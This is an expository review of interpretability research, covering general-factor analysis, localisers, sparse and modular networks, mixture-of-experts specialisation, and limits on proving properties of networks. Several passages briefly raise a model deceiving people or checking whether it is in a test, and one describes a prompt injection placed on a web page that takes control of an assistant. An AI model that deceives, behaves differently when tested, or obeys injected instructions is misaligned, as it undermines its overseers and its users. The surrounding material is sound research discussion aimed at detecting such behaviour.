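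Two tests chosen this way share about 250 abilities. If every ability varies equally between people, the correlation between the tests is the number they share, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers they use:

r = 250 ÷ √(500 × 500) = 0.5

The overlap varies a little by chance, so most pairs of tests will have a correlation between 0.47 and 0.53. With *k* tests that all have the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

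share = (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

For ten tests, this is (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 55%. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, although the scores came from a thousand unrelated abilities.

Thomson's model is too simple to describe the brain well. If every test used a random half of all abilities, damage to any large group of abilities would lower every score by a similar amount. But some patients lose language and can still reason. Real tests also form groups. For example, vocabulary scores correlate more with reading than with mental rotation.

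Two later theories explain the correlations differently:

- **Process overlap**, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, holds that each test uses some specialised processes and some shared ones, such as keeping a goal in mind. The shared processes come up in many tests and can limit performance on all of them. This fits the multiple-demand network well, but the shared part is itself a set of processes.
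- **Mutual reinforcement**, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, holds that abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

A small example shows how reinforcement creates a correlation. Suppose a child's reading and vocabulary would reach independent levels *K*₁ and *K*₂ if neither affected the other, and each also gains a fraction *M* of the other's final level:

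x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

If *K*₁ and *K*₂ vary equally between children, solving these equations gives a correlation of 2*M* ÷ (1 + *M*²). When *M* is a quarter, the correlation is 0.47. The equations have no term for general intelligence, but the scores still correlate almost as strongly as in Thomson's model.

The general factor also describes differences between people, not how any one person thinks. Faster computers run spreadsheets, games and web browsers better, so scores on the three will correlate across computers even if the programs use different algorithms.

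### The general factor in language models

Researchers have repeated this analysis with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component explained nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and three together explained about 97%. The first component reflected general performance, the second mainly reasoning, and the third mainly programming.

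This is a much stronger general factor than psychologists usually find in people. But under Thomson's formula, independent abilities can produce it too. If ten benchmarks each drew on a random 78% of a model's independent abilities, they would correlate with each other at about 0.78, and their first component would explain 80% of the variation.

One model may also have a hundred times as many weights as another and train on far more text, whereas human brains are all fairly similar in size. Within each family of models, Ruan and colleagues found that the components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If larger models learn more of Michaud's separate units of skill, their scores will improve on every benchmark without any general mechanism.

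Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI reported a similar pattern among newer models in 2025, with one dimension again dominating. A second dimension separated out models that were good at long tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Burnham asked whether the main dimension exists because skills generalise or because developers work on all the benchmarks at once, but the scores are consistent with both explanations.

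The one-algorithm view and its alternatives all predict a strong general factor, so finding one is little help in choosing between them. Experiments on a single model would be more useful. If training a model only on chess made it better at planning journeys, that would be evidence of a shared process. Researchers would have to compare it with a model that had received the same amount of unrelated training, in case any extra training had the same effect.

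### Looking for a language network in language models

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied Fedorenko's localiser to 18 language models. They gave each model sentences and strings of nonsense words, then selected the small proportion of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the nonsense words. Ablating these units severely impaired the models on language tasks, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen units had much less effect. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than randomly chosen units did.

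The researchers then used localisers for the multiple-demand network and for reasoning about other people's thoughts. Some models had specialised units for these abilities and others did not, so learning to predict text does not always produce the human division.

Finding units that language depends on is only half of a double dissociation, and the other half is harder to test in a language model than in a person. Patients with severe language problems can solve a sum written in digits or point to the missing piece of a pattern, but a language model receives every problem as tokens. Damaging its language units might stop it from understanding the question while leaving its ability to calculate intact. Researchers would need to supply the numbers another way, such as by directly setting the activations that represent them.

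### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily check whether their methods find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on something that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. The behaviour they studied was the chip starting up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

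Disabling any single one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these were needed only for Donkey Kong, and a researcher might easily have called them "Donkey Kong transistors".

The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders. Disabling a transistor may make only one game fail because that game happens to use one of these circuits in a way that the others don't. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, the results meet the formal definition of a double dissociation, even though neither transistor is specialised for a game.

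Other methods also gave plausible but misleading results:

- Some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those examined had a direct role in setting it.
- Average activity across parts of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but they were only a by-product of its calculations.
- A method that looks for influences between regions found some real connections and missed others.
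- A method that summarises all the activity in a few patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

More data would not have solved the problem, because Jonas and Kording already had a perfect wiring diagram of the chip and a complete record of its activity. They suggest testing behaviours that isolate one function. If the chip had only added numbers, disabling transistors might have revealed the adder.

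The study casts less doubt on the evidence for the language network than it may seem to. It tested only three games, and a fourth might have shown that a "Donkey Kong transistor" was not specific to Donkey Kong. Researchers have tested the language network on many kinds of task, and the results from scans and brain injuries agree. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, could reveal a broad division of labour, but they don't think locating a function amounts to understanding it.

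The chip also differs from a brain in where it keeps its instructions. Donkey Kong and Pitfall are different programs in memory, and the same transistors run both, so looking for a game among the transistors was bound to fail. A trained network stores its instructions and its facts in the same weights, so ablating weights can remove something specific to one task. It can also damage a general-purpose operation that only one of the tested tasks needed, and the two cases may look identical until researchers try more tasks.

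### From brains to networks

The brain is a useful source of ideas about artificial networks, but some reasons for its organisation don't apply to them. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so the brain benefits from keeping neurons that work together close to one another. In most artificial networks, a neuron's position within its layer doesn't affect the output, so two neurons could be swapped, along with their connections, without changing anything the network computes. A function that occupies one patch of cortex might therefore be scattered across a layer of an artificial network, even if it were just as separable from other functions.

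Brain scans are also less detailed than measurements of a language model. A scan tracks blood flow, and each point in the image covers a very large number of neurons. In a language model, researchers can read every activation, repeat an experiment exactly and undo any damage. This lets them run tests that no neuroscientist could perform on a person, but the microprocessor study suggests that they still need a good idea of what to look for.

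*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. The paper recommends the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr introduced. For a cash register, these are what it computes (a sum), the procedure it follows (adding digits and carrying) and the machinery that carries out the procedure.

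He and colleagues apply the same levels to deception in AI. Researchers would first need to define deception and find out when a model does it, then work out how the model represents the truth and decides to say something else, and finally locate the parts of the model responsible. They think that interpretability research has concentrated on the last step and neglected the first. Without a definition, researchers who found units that are active whenever a model says something false might not know whether the cause was deception, ordinary error or the writing of fiction.

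## Whether networks can be trained to come apart

Brains and existing networks show how intelligence is organised under particular conditions. Developers choose the conditions under which they train a model, so they could try to make its parts easier to separate. If this worked without major drawbacks, the separable-parts view could be true of future models even if it is false of today's.

### Restricting how a system is built

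In the 2025 discussion of Byrnes's question about inscrutable numbers, a reply attributed to the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy compared AI to computer security. Engineers make a complex product secure by restricting how they build it. They may be able to prove a program safe quite easily if they write it in a suitable formal language. It would be much harder to prove anything important about a finished machine-code program that someone else wrote without security in mind. Leahy thought there were probably methods that reliably produce safe algorithms, but doubted that anyone could take 175 billion numbers from an ordinary training run and prove them safe.

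Leahy's example was the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a rule applied repeatedly to a positive whole number. The rule halves the number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Nobody had proved it at the time, despite enormous effort. Engineers can avoid such problems by never building a system whose safety depends on one.

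Another participant objected that Leahy's original wording overstated how little anyone could prove about this process. Mathematicians have shown, for example, that for large enough *n*, at least *n*^0.84 of the numbers up to *n* reach 1. Leahy conceded that it was imprecise. Someone else pointed out that computers have confirmed the conjecture for every number up to 2⁷¹, which covers every 64-bit starting number. A property that nobody can prove in general may therefore be easy to establish for the inputs that matter. Byrnes suggested a better example. A programmer can easily write code that is certain to stop, but for some binaries nobody can tell in practice whether they will ever stop.

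John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that other kinds of AI only look easier to interpret than deep learning. A textbook diagram of causes might have arrows from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet sidewalk". The labels make it easy to read, but the mathematics doesn't use them. If random strings replaced the labels, a reader would have to work out what each node stood for, which is the same problem researchers face with the neurons in a network.

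A commenter thought Wentworth's title went too far. A probabilistic program with five unlabelled numbers is clearly easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but nobody could understand either one if the program needed a trillion and the network a quadrillion. Another commenter expected the two approaches to need similar numbers of parameters, except where people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support a detailed model.

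In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn attributes the difficulty of interpreting models to what they learn. Any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent most of what people write about, so 1a3orn expects it to be just as hard to interpret at first. Some alternatives would be harder, such as a system modelled closely on the brain, where researchers would have to follow signals that arrive at irregular times and might struggle even to read the strength of a connection.

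These are good reasons not to expect much from replacing networks with logic. They are weaker objections to Leahy's general advice, because developers can keep the network and restrict how it learns. Researchers would still have to work out what each part represents, but they might have fewer connections to consider at once.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had just a few connections.

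The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do it while everything else was fixed at its average activity. At the same level of task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model also severely damaged its performance on the task.

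One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two main steps:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's value, which raises the score of a double mark if it is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

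The whole circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. The two neurons and the parts of the attention head that use them have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model gets both right. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model closes one bracket when it should close two. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar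 ability made the same mistake, which suggests that studying a sparse model can reveal something about dense ones.

### How well the sparse circuits hold up

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained similar models on children's stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search for small circuits could find circuits the model didn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a boy's name and "when" after a girl's. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned that rule.

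In a more realistic task, the model read sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and had to choose "him". In all the examples used for the search, the two people were opposite sexes. The search often returned a circuit that chose the pronoun for the opposite sex to the second name, which fails when both people are the same sex. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have been doing something else.

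Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Drori also completely switched off unneeded components instead of fixing them at their average activity, which produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. One commenter recommended searching for damaging combinations of ablations, the method Bushnaq and colleagues used to test their explanation of "her".

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, without choosing a task. They recorded where the model's predictions changed and had a language model describe those places, for example as "the word after an opening quotation mark". They then tested each description on new text. A description passed if restoring the weight only in the places described undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else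 undid no more than 25%.

By the strictest measure, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had a reliable short description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps a great deal, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still lack such a description. The reliable descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, so a researcher would still need to find out what it contributes.

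### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model, and they had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues describe the same limit and say that sparse training still needs substantially more computing power.

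For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero produces simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, partly because there are more possible places for the connections. When one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, recording which ones they are takes about 11 bits per non-zero weight. A sparse network therefore stores much of what it has learned in which connections it has, and a count of its non-zero weights understates the length of its description.

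The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

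### Encouraging separate modules

Other researchers have tried milder restrictions. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, and *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) explains why this doesn't encourage modules. Suppose two signals pass through a layer separately, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squares add up to 2. If the layer mixes the signals, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the squares still add up to 2, so weight decay doesn't discourage mixing. A penalty on absolute values would rise from 2 to 2.8. The study proposes penalties that also depend on how active the neurons are, based on the effects of noise during training, and finds that these produce modules.

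This suggests that some entanglement is accidental, since nothing in training discourages it. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* likewise reports that small image classifiers could learn more clearly divided connections with little loss of accuracy. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) found useful modules in networks trained with a brain-inspired method on many simple tasks.

But separate connections don't guarantee separate functions. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) added a penalty that encouraged networks to form clusters that don't interact. According to a later summary of this work, the clustered networks had smaller circuits, but their clusters were no more specialised by task. Someone studying one cluster would have fewer connections to follow, but might still find part of every skill in it.

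Specialised modules can also depend on one another. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) compares two ways of training image classifiers whose modules compete. When all the modules were active, they specialised but came to rely on each other, whereas when only some were active, each learned to work without the rest. Only the second method would let researchers study or remove a module without worrying much about the others.

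Two studies of language models report no loss of performance. *CORTEX* (2026) sorts groups of weights into shared and specialised modules, according to how text from different fields would change them in training. The resulting models predicted text better than before. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between the directions of different features. A model with 2 billion weights answered mathematics questions about as well with a strong penalty as with none. However, the researchers applied the penalty only when fine-tuning an existing model, and less overlap between features doesn't mean that the computations connecting them are simple.

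### Choosing where a network learns

Developers can also decide in advance where a network should store something. *Gradient Routing* (2024) controls which weights each training example can change. It does this by multiplying some of the corrections to the weights by zero. For example, developers could let articles about dangerous viruses change only one part of the network. If all of the network's knowledge of the subject were stored there, they could later remove it by deleting that part.

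Developers don't need to label every example, but they have to know what they want to isolate. They can recognise an article about viruses more easily than an example that will teach a model to deceive. The rest of the network also remains active while the model processes the article, so the chosen part may learn to rely on other parts. Removing the chosen part could delete the knowledge, but studying it alone might not explain how the model uses that knowledge.

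*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts a readable step at the end of the network instead. Just before the model chooses a token, it rewrites its activations as a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. Training randomly switches off the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it. Researchers can then calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the output. But they can't tell from this sum how the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, selected those concepts.

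### What experts specialise in

Many large language models already have separate modules, which developers adopted to save computing power. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains a set of small networks called experts, typically between 8 and 128, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If one expert handled medicine and another handled law, researchers could study them individually without further changes to the model.

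Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, find some support for this hope. They tested how well individual neurons in 12 models detected 58 concepts. Neurons in experts usually did better than those in dense models, especially when the router used a small share of the experts. The comparison favours experts somewhat, because the researchers chose the best one for each concept and a mixture-of-experts model offers many more candidates.

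They then had a language model describe hundreds of experts. Most descriptions were good enough to predict which passages would strongly activate an expert. The experts tended to specialize in narrow tasks rather than whole subjects. For example, one closed brackets in mathematical formatting, and another completed the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach a less encouraging conclusion in *RouterInterp*. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted these features by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 would fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the features fell into an average of 11.3 groups out of about 50. Features chosen at random would have fallen into about 16.6, so each expert's features were only somewhat related.

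Lasy and colleagues think this resembles superposition. Unrelated subjects rarely come up together, so one expert can handle several without much interference. Developers also train routers to spread work evenly, which can force them to send text on one subject to many experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that in three other models, the same small group of experts received most of the work whatever the subject.

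*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that routers send tokens with similar activations to similar experts. Researchers therefore have to understand how the model arranges its activations to understand what an expert specialises in, and this is the problem they had hoped to avoid by using separate experts.

The most recent study, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, helps to explain the disagreement. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at neurons inside the experts of six models and, for each subject, selected the 6.25% that contributed most. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples on different subjects shared only 15–24%. Most of the neurons specific to a subject were in a minority of experts, which also contained neurons for other subjects. The models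 are therefore specialised by subject, but this specialisation doesn't follow the boundaries between experts.

### What the penalty means

The entanglement of a network's functions is probably an accident of training if separating them barely reduces the network's ability, and probably useful if separating them reduces it greatly. The results so far seem mixed, with almost no penalty for milder restrictions and a penalty of 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse models. But the milder methods leave much more of the network unexplained, so their small penalty doesn't show that full separation would have a small penalty too.

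Much of the large penalty may come from hardware, so it doesn't show that entanglement is useful either. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On the chip Gao and colleagues discuss, the circuits designed for this are about 16 times as fast as the rest. If a chip treats a table with one non-zero weight in 1,000 as a solid block, it performs about 1,000 multiplications for every useful one. In principle, this could account for the entire penalty. Gao and colleagues also report that their training method leaves many neurons unused, which a better method might avoid.

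A fairer test would compare sparse and dense networks with the same number of non-zero weights, and count only multiplications by non-zero weights. If the sparse network did equally well, the penalty would be an engineering problem. If it still did much worse even with better training methods, that would be better evidence that entanglement helps. Gao and colleagues think that a small amount of superposition may always be an advantage, and that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

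Even then, some of the benefit might come from sharing that is easy to understand. Many functions in a program can call the same sorting routine without making the program hard to read. A method that penalised every connection between modules would discourage this kind of sharing too, so the resulting loss in performance would be larger than the loss needed to make a network legible.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a leading dense one only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would need far less computing power than matching the whole model, but researchers would have to choose examples that covered the behaviour well. Drori's circuit for choosing pronouns worked on the examples used to find it but failed when both people were of the same sex. A sparse model of deception could fail in the same way on a kind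 of lie that its examples left out.

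## From understanding to verification

A guarantee about a model has to cover inputs nobody thought to test, such as a kind of lie missing from the examples. If the model runs one compact algorithm, researchers would have to prove that the algorithm behaves acceptably whatever knowledge it is using. If the model has many separable mechanisms, they would need an accurate account of each one and a proof about how they act together. If the model's contents have no short description, researchers could prove only properties that don't depend on those contents, such as that the output never exceeds 100 because the network's last step caps it.

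### Short programs can be unpredictable

Finding a compact algorithm inside a model wouldn't necessarily make its behaviour predictable. For example, the Collatz rule fits on one line, but it takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26 and 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program takes any program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code. If the checker outputs yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if it outputs no, the contrary program stops. The checker is therefore wrong when the contrary program is given its own code. Legg's proof about predictors uses the same argument.

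Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any program will ever print a certain password. If a program prints nothing and we add a final line that prints the password, the new program prints it only if the original stops. The checker would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

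These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and can choose to write programs that make this easy, as Leahy recommended. A language model also takes a fixed number of steps to produce each token, so that calculation always stops. Checking it on every possible input is possible in principle but would take too much computation.

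Rice's theorem is more relevant to an agent that can write programs and run them without a time limit, as the general algorithm Ruthenis describes presumably could. Questions about what the agent will do then include questions about what those programs will do, and no method can answer all of them. The most general kind of intelligence might therefore be the hardest to verify, even if its description is short.

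### Predicting a system without running it

A 2022 forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that advanced AI will probably be computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can predict what it will do without running it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without following every moment until then, but ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting the effects of an invasive species. The author expects an AI agent acting in the world to be more like the invasive species, so researchers would learn little from studying its circuits that they couldn't learn more efficiently by running it. Simple models can reliably predict only limited things about such systems. The author therefore prefers simple safety measures, such as restricting the actions an AI can take.

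One commenter replied that nobody can predict the individual moves of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model is checking whether it is still in a test environment, even if they cannot predict its next action. The commenter also pointed out that it is hard to find out whether a model is deceptive by running it, since running it might let it carry out the deception.

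Another commenter thought the argument proved too much, because we can predict a lot about people from their goals and habits. The author agreed but said the difficulty was identifying someone's intentions from their brain. A third objected that predictability is a matter of degree, and that chemists' simplified models work well in new situations while ecologists' often don't. A commenter who sided with the author argued that detecting deception inside a model would not be enough, because an AI could cause a disaster through its interactions with the world even if nothing inside it looked like an intention to do harm.

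The Collatz rule shows why irreducibility need not prevent verification. Nobody knows a general shortcut for calculating how many steps a starting number will take to reach 1. But an odd number is always followed by an even one, because the rule triples the odd number, which gives another odd number, and then adds one. That proof covers every starting number. A similar property could support a guarantee about an AI, even if nobody can forecast everything the AI will do. Guaranteeing a long-term outcome would be much harder, such as that no customer of an AI-run company will come to harm in the next ten years.

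### When every part has to be right

Suppose a guarantee depends on 1,000 parts of a network all working as researchers have described them, and each description has a 99.9% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all the descriptions are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of all of them, the researchers would have to be about 99.999% sure of each. Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 parts in a very small language model. At 99.9% confidence in each, the chance that all 10,000 descriptions are right is about one in 22,000.

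Mistakes may not be independent. If they all come from the same faulty tool, they will tend to occur together, and the chance that all 1,000 descriptions are right could be as high as 99.9%. If no two mistakes ever occur together, that chance could be zero. Researchers can't calculate their confidence in the whole from their confidence in the parts unless they know why they make mistakes.

Making a guarantee depend on fewer parts is usually more effective than making every description more accurate. If it depends on ten parts, and each part's description has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 99%. The best case is a single part that every output has to pass through.

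Accurate descriptions of the parts may still leave out what happens when they work together. One part of an AI assistant might fetch web pages, and another might follow instructions in any text the assistant reads. Each part matches its description, but together they let a stranger control the assistant by putting instructions on a web page. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, and some problems arise only when three or more parts interact. Researchers can rule out most combinations if each part affects only a few others, as in Simon's building, but not if every part affects every other.

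### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues had to deal with these problems when they proved a minimum accuracy for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Each network has one layer and one attention head. Each proof combines a mathematical argument that a certain calculation can never overstate the accuracy of any network with this design, and the result of that calculation for one particular network. Someone who misunderstands the network therefore can't prove something false about its accuracy, but the accuracy they can guarantee may be very low.

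When a number goes up by 1, the network gives it about 3.4 times as much attention. The largest number gets about 53% of the attention if the list is 40, 39, 39 and 39, and more than 99% if the list is 40, 35, 35 and 35. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

The researchers used this understanding to reduce the number of cases they had to check. In the list 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, a mixture of 10 and 20 can do no more harm than the worse of the two would do alone, because attention produces a weighted average. The researchers therefore only had to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. By their formulas, lengthening the lists from four numbers to ten multiplies the arithmetic needed to run every input by about 170 billion, but multiplies the arithmetic needed for this proof by only about six.

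Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, so the researchers can replace the table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, which was about 620 times as strong as the next one. They can also group the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. Each step saves arithmetic by replacing a detail of the network with a worst case, which is why the guaranteed accuracy fell from 95% to 70%.

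The result also depends on how well the researchers choose their worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds −*y* to the score of the right answer and another adds +*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but taking the worst case of each part separately means using *y* = 10 for the first and *y* = 0 for the second, which gives −10. Including the second part's dependence on *y* when calculating the first gives the correct total. When Gross and colleagues left out a step of this kind, the accuracy they could guarantee fell from 70% to 35%, with about the same amount of arithmetic. In another short proof, a crude bound on the error in one table reduced the guaranteed accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%.

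More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Proofs that used only the strongest attention pattern tended to guarantee higher accuracy for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. Researchers could therefore judge how faithful an explanation is by the strength of its guarantee.

The biggest obstacle is noise, the small values left in the weights once researchers have accounted for everything they understand. Suppose 1,000 of these each move a score up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.3, too little to matter when the right answer leads by 1. But if they all push the same way, the total is 10. A proof has to allow for that unless someone can show it doesn't happen.

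Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to simplify the tables of weights that combine to produce the attention scores. Simplifying the combined table caused only a small error. When they instead simplified each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, researchers could understand every important mechanism in a large network and still be unable to prove much about it.

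They suggest that researchers could give up worst-case proofs and estimate what the noise typically does. Such an estimate might not hold if someone searches for an input that makes the model misbehave.

A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. Naming the largest of four numbers is easy to express as a formula, but nobody has a formula for never manipulating anyone.

### Extracting a program from a network

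Researchers can sometimes avoid the noise by translating a network into an ordinary program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest network that does the task perfectly in tests.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
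3. Group its internal states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find short formulas for how the labels change, and write them as a Python program.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four tight clusters, which corresponded to two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program adds the digits in each column and carries when necessary, as people do on paper. The researchers then used verification software to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including pairs they had never tested.

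The second step can make the program much more readable. One network added the last five numbers in a list, but before simplification its program was full of unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. The simplified program just stored the last five numbers and added them. The network's computation was simple, but its weights made it look complicated.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, even though the researchers had left out every task their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Sometimes noise blurred the clusters, so a few entries in the table of states were wrong. In other cases the network used continuous quantities, for example to track which digit had been most common so far. The networks were also tiny, with at most 81 numbers in their internal state.

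The proof about addition applies to the program, not the network. On a much longer list, small inaccuracies in the network's state might build up until it made a mistake. Developers can avoid this by using the program instead of the network. To do the same with a language model, they would need a program that contained everything useful the model had learned, which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's standard for understanding a network.

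### How hard it is to find a circuit

A researcher has to find a mechanism before proving anything about it. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that the search can be infeasible even with complete access to the network. One example is finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. Testing every subset of 60 neurons at a billion a second would take about 37 years, and each extra neuron would double the time.

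Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. An alternative to testing every subset that was fast in every case would also provide fast methods for many other problems that have resisted decades of effort. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

One of their proofs turns a puzzle about friendships into a network. The puzzle is whether a group of people includes a certain number, say four, who all know one another. The network has one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more. It has a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons or fewer only if the group includes four such people. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest circuit in every network could therefore quickly solve the puzzle for any group and any number, and that is a well-known NP-hard problem.

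Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many other questions that researchers ask about circuits:

| What a researcher wants to find | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Smallest circuit that is sufficient for one input | NP-hard |
| Smallest circuit that is sufficient for every input | Probably harder still |
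| Smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard |
| Smallest set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Any sufficient circuit for one input, plus one neuron it can't do without | Feasible |
| Neurons that respond to one set of examples but not another | Feasible |

Finding the smallest sufficient circuit remains hard even when the number of layers is limited. A fast method can't guarantee a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest as a researcher likes in percentage terms. Methods that are right with high probability don't help either, if the usual assumptions about hard problems are correct. These results don't exclude a weaker guarantee, such as a sufficient circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

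The easier circuit problem in the table has a simple solution. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so if researchers remove neurons in a fixed order, at some point removing one more must break the behaviour. They can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit works and has at least one essential neuron, but any number of the others may be unnecessary.

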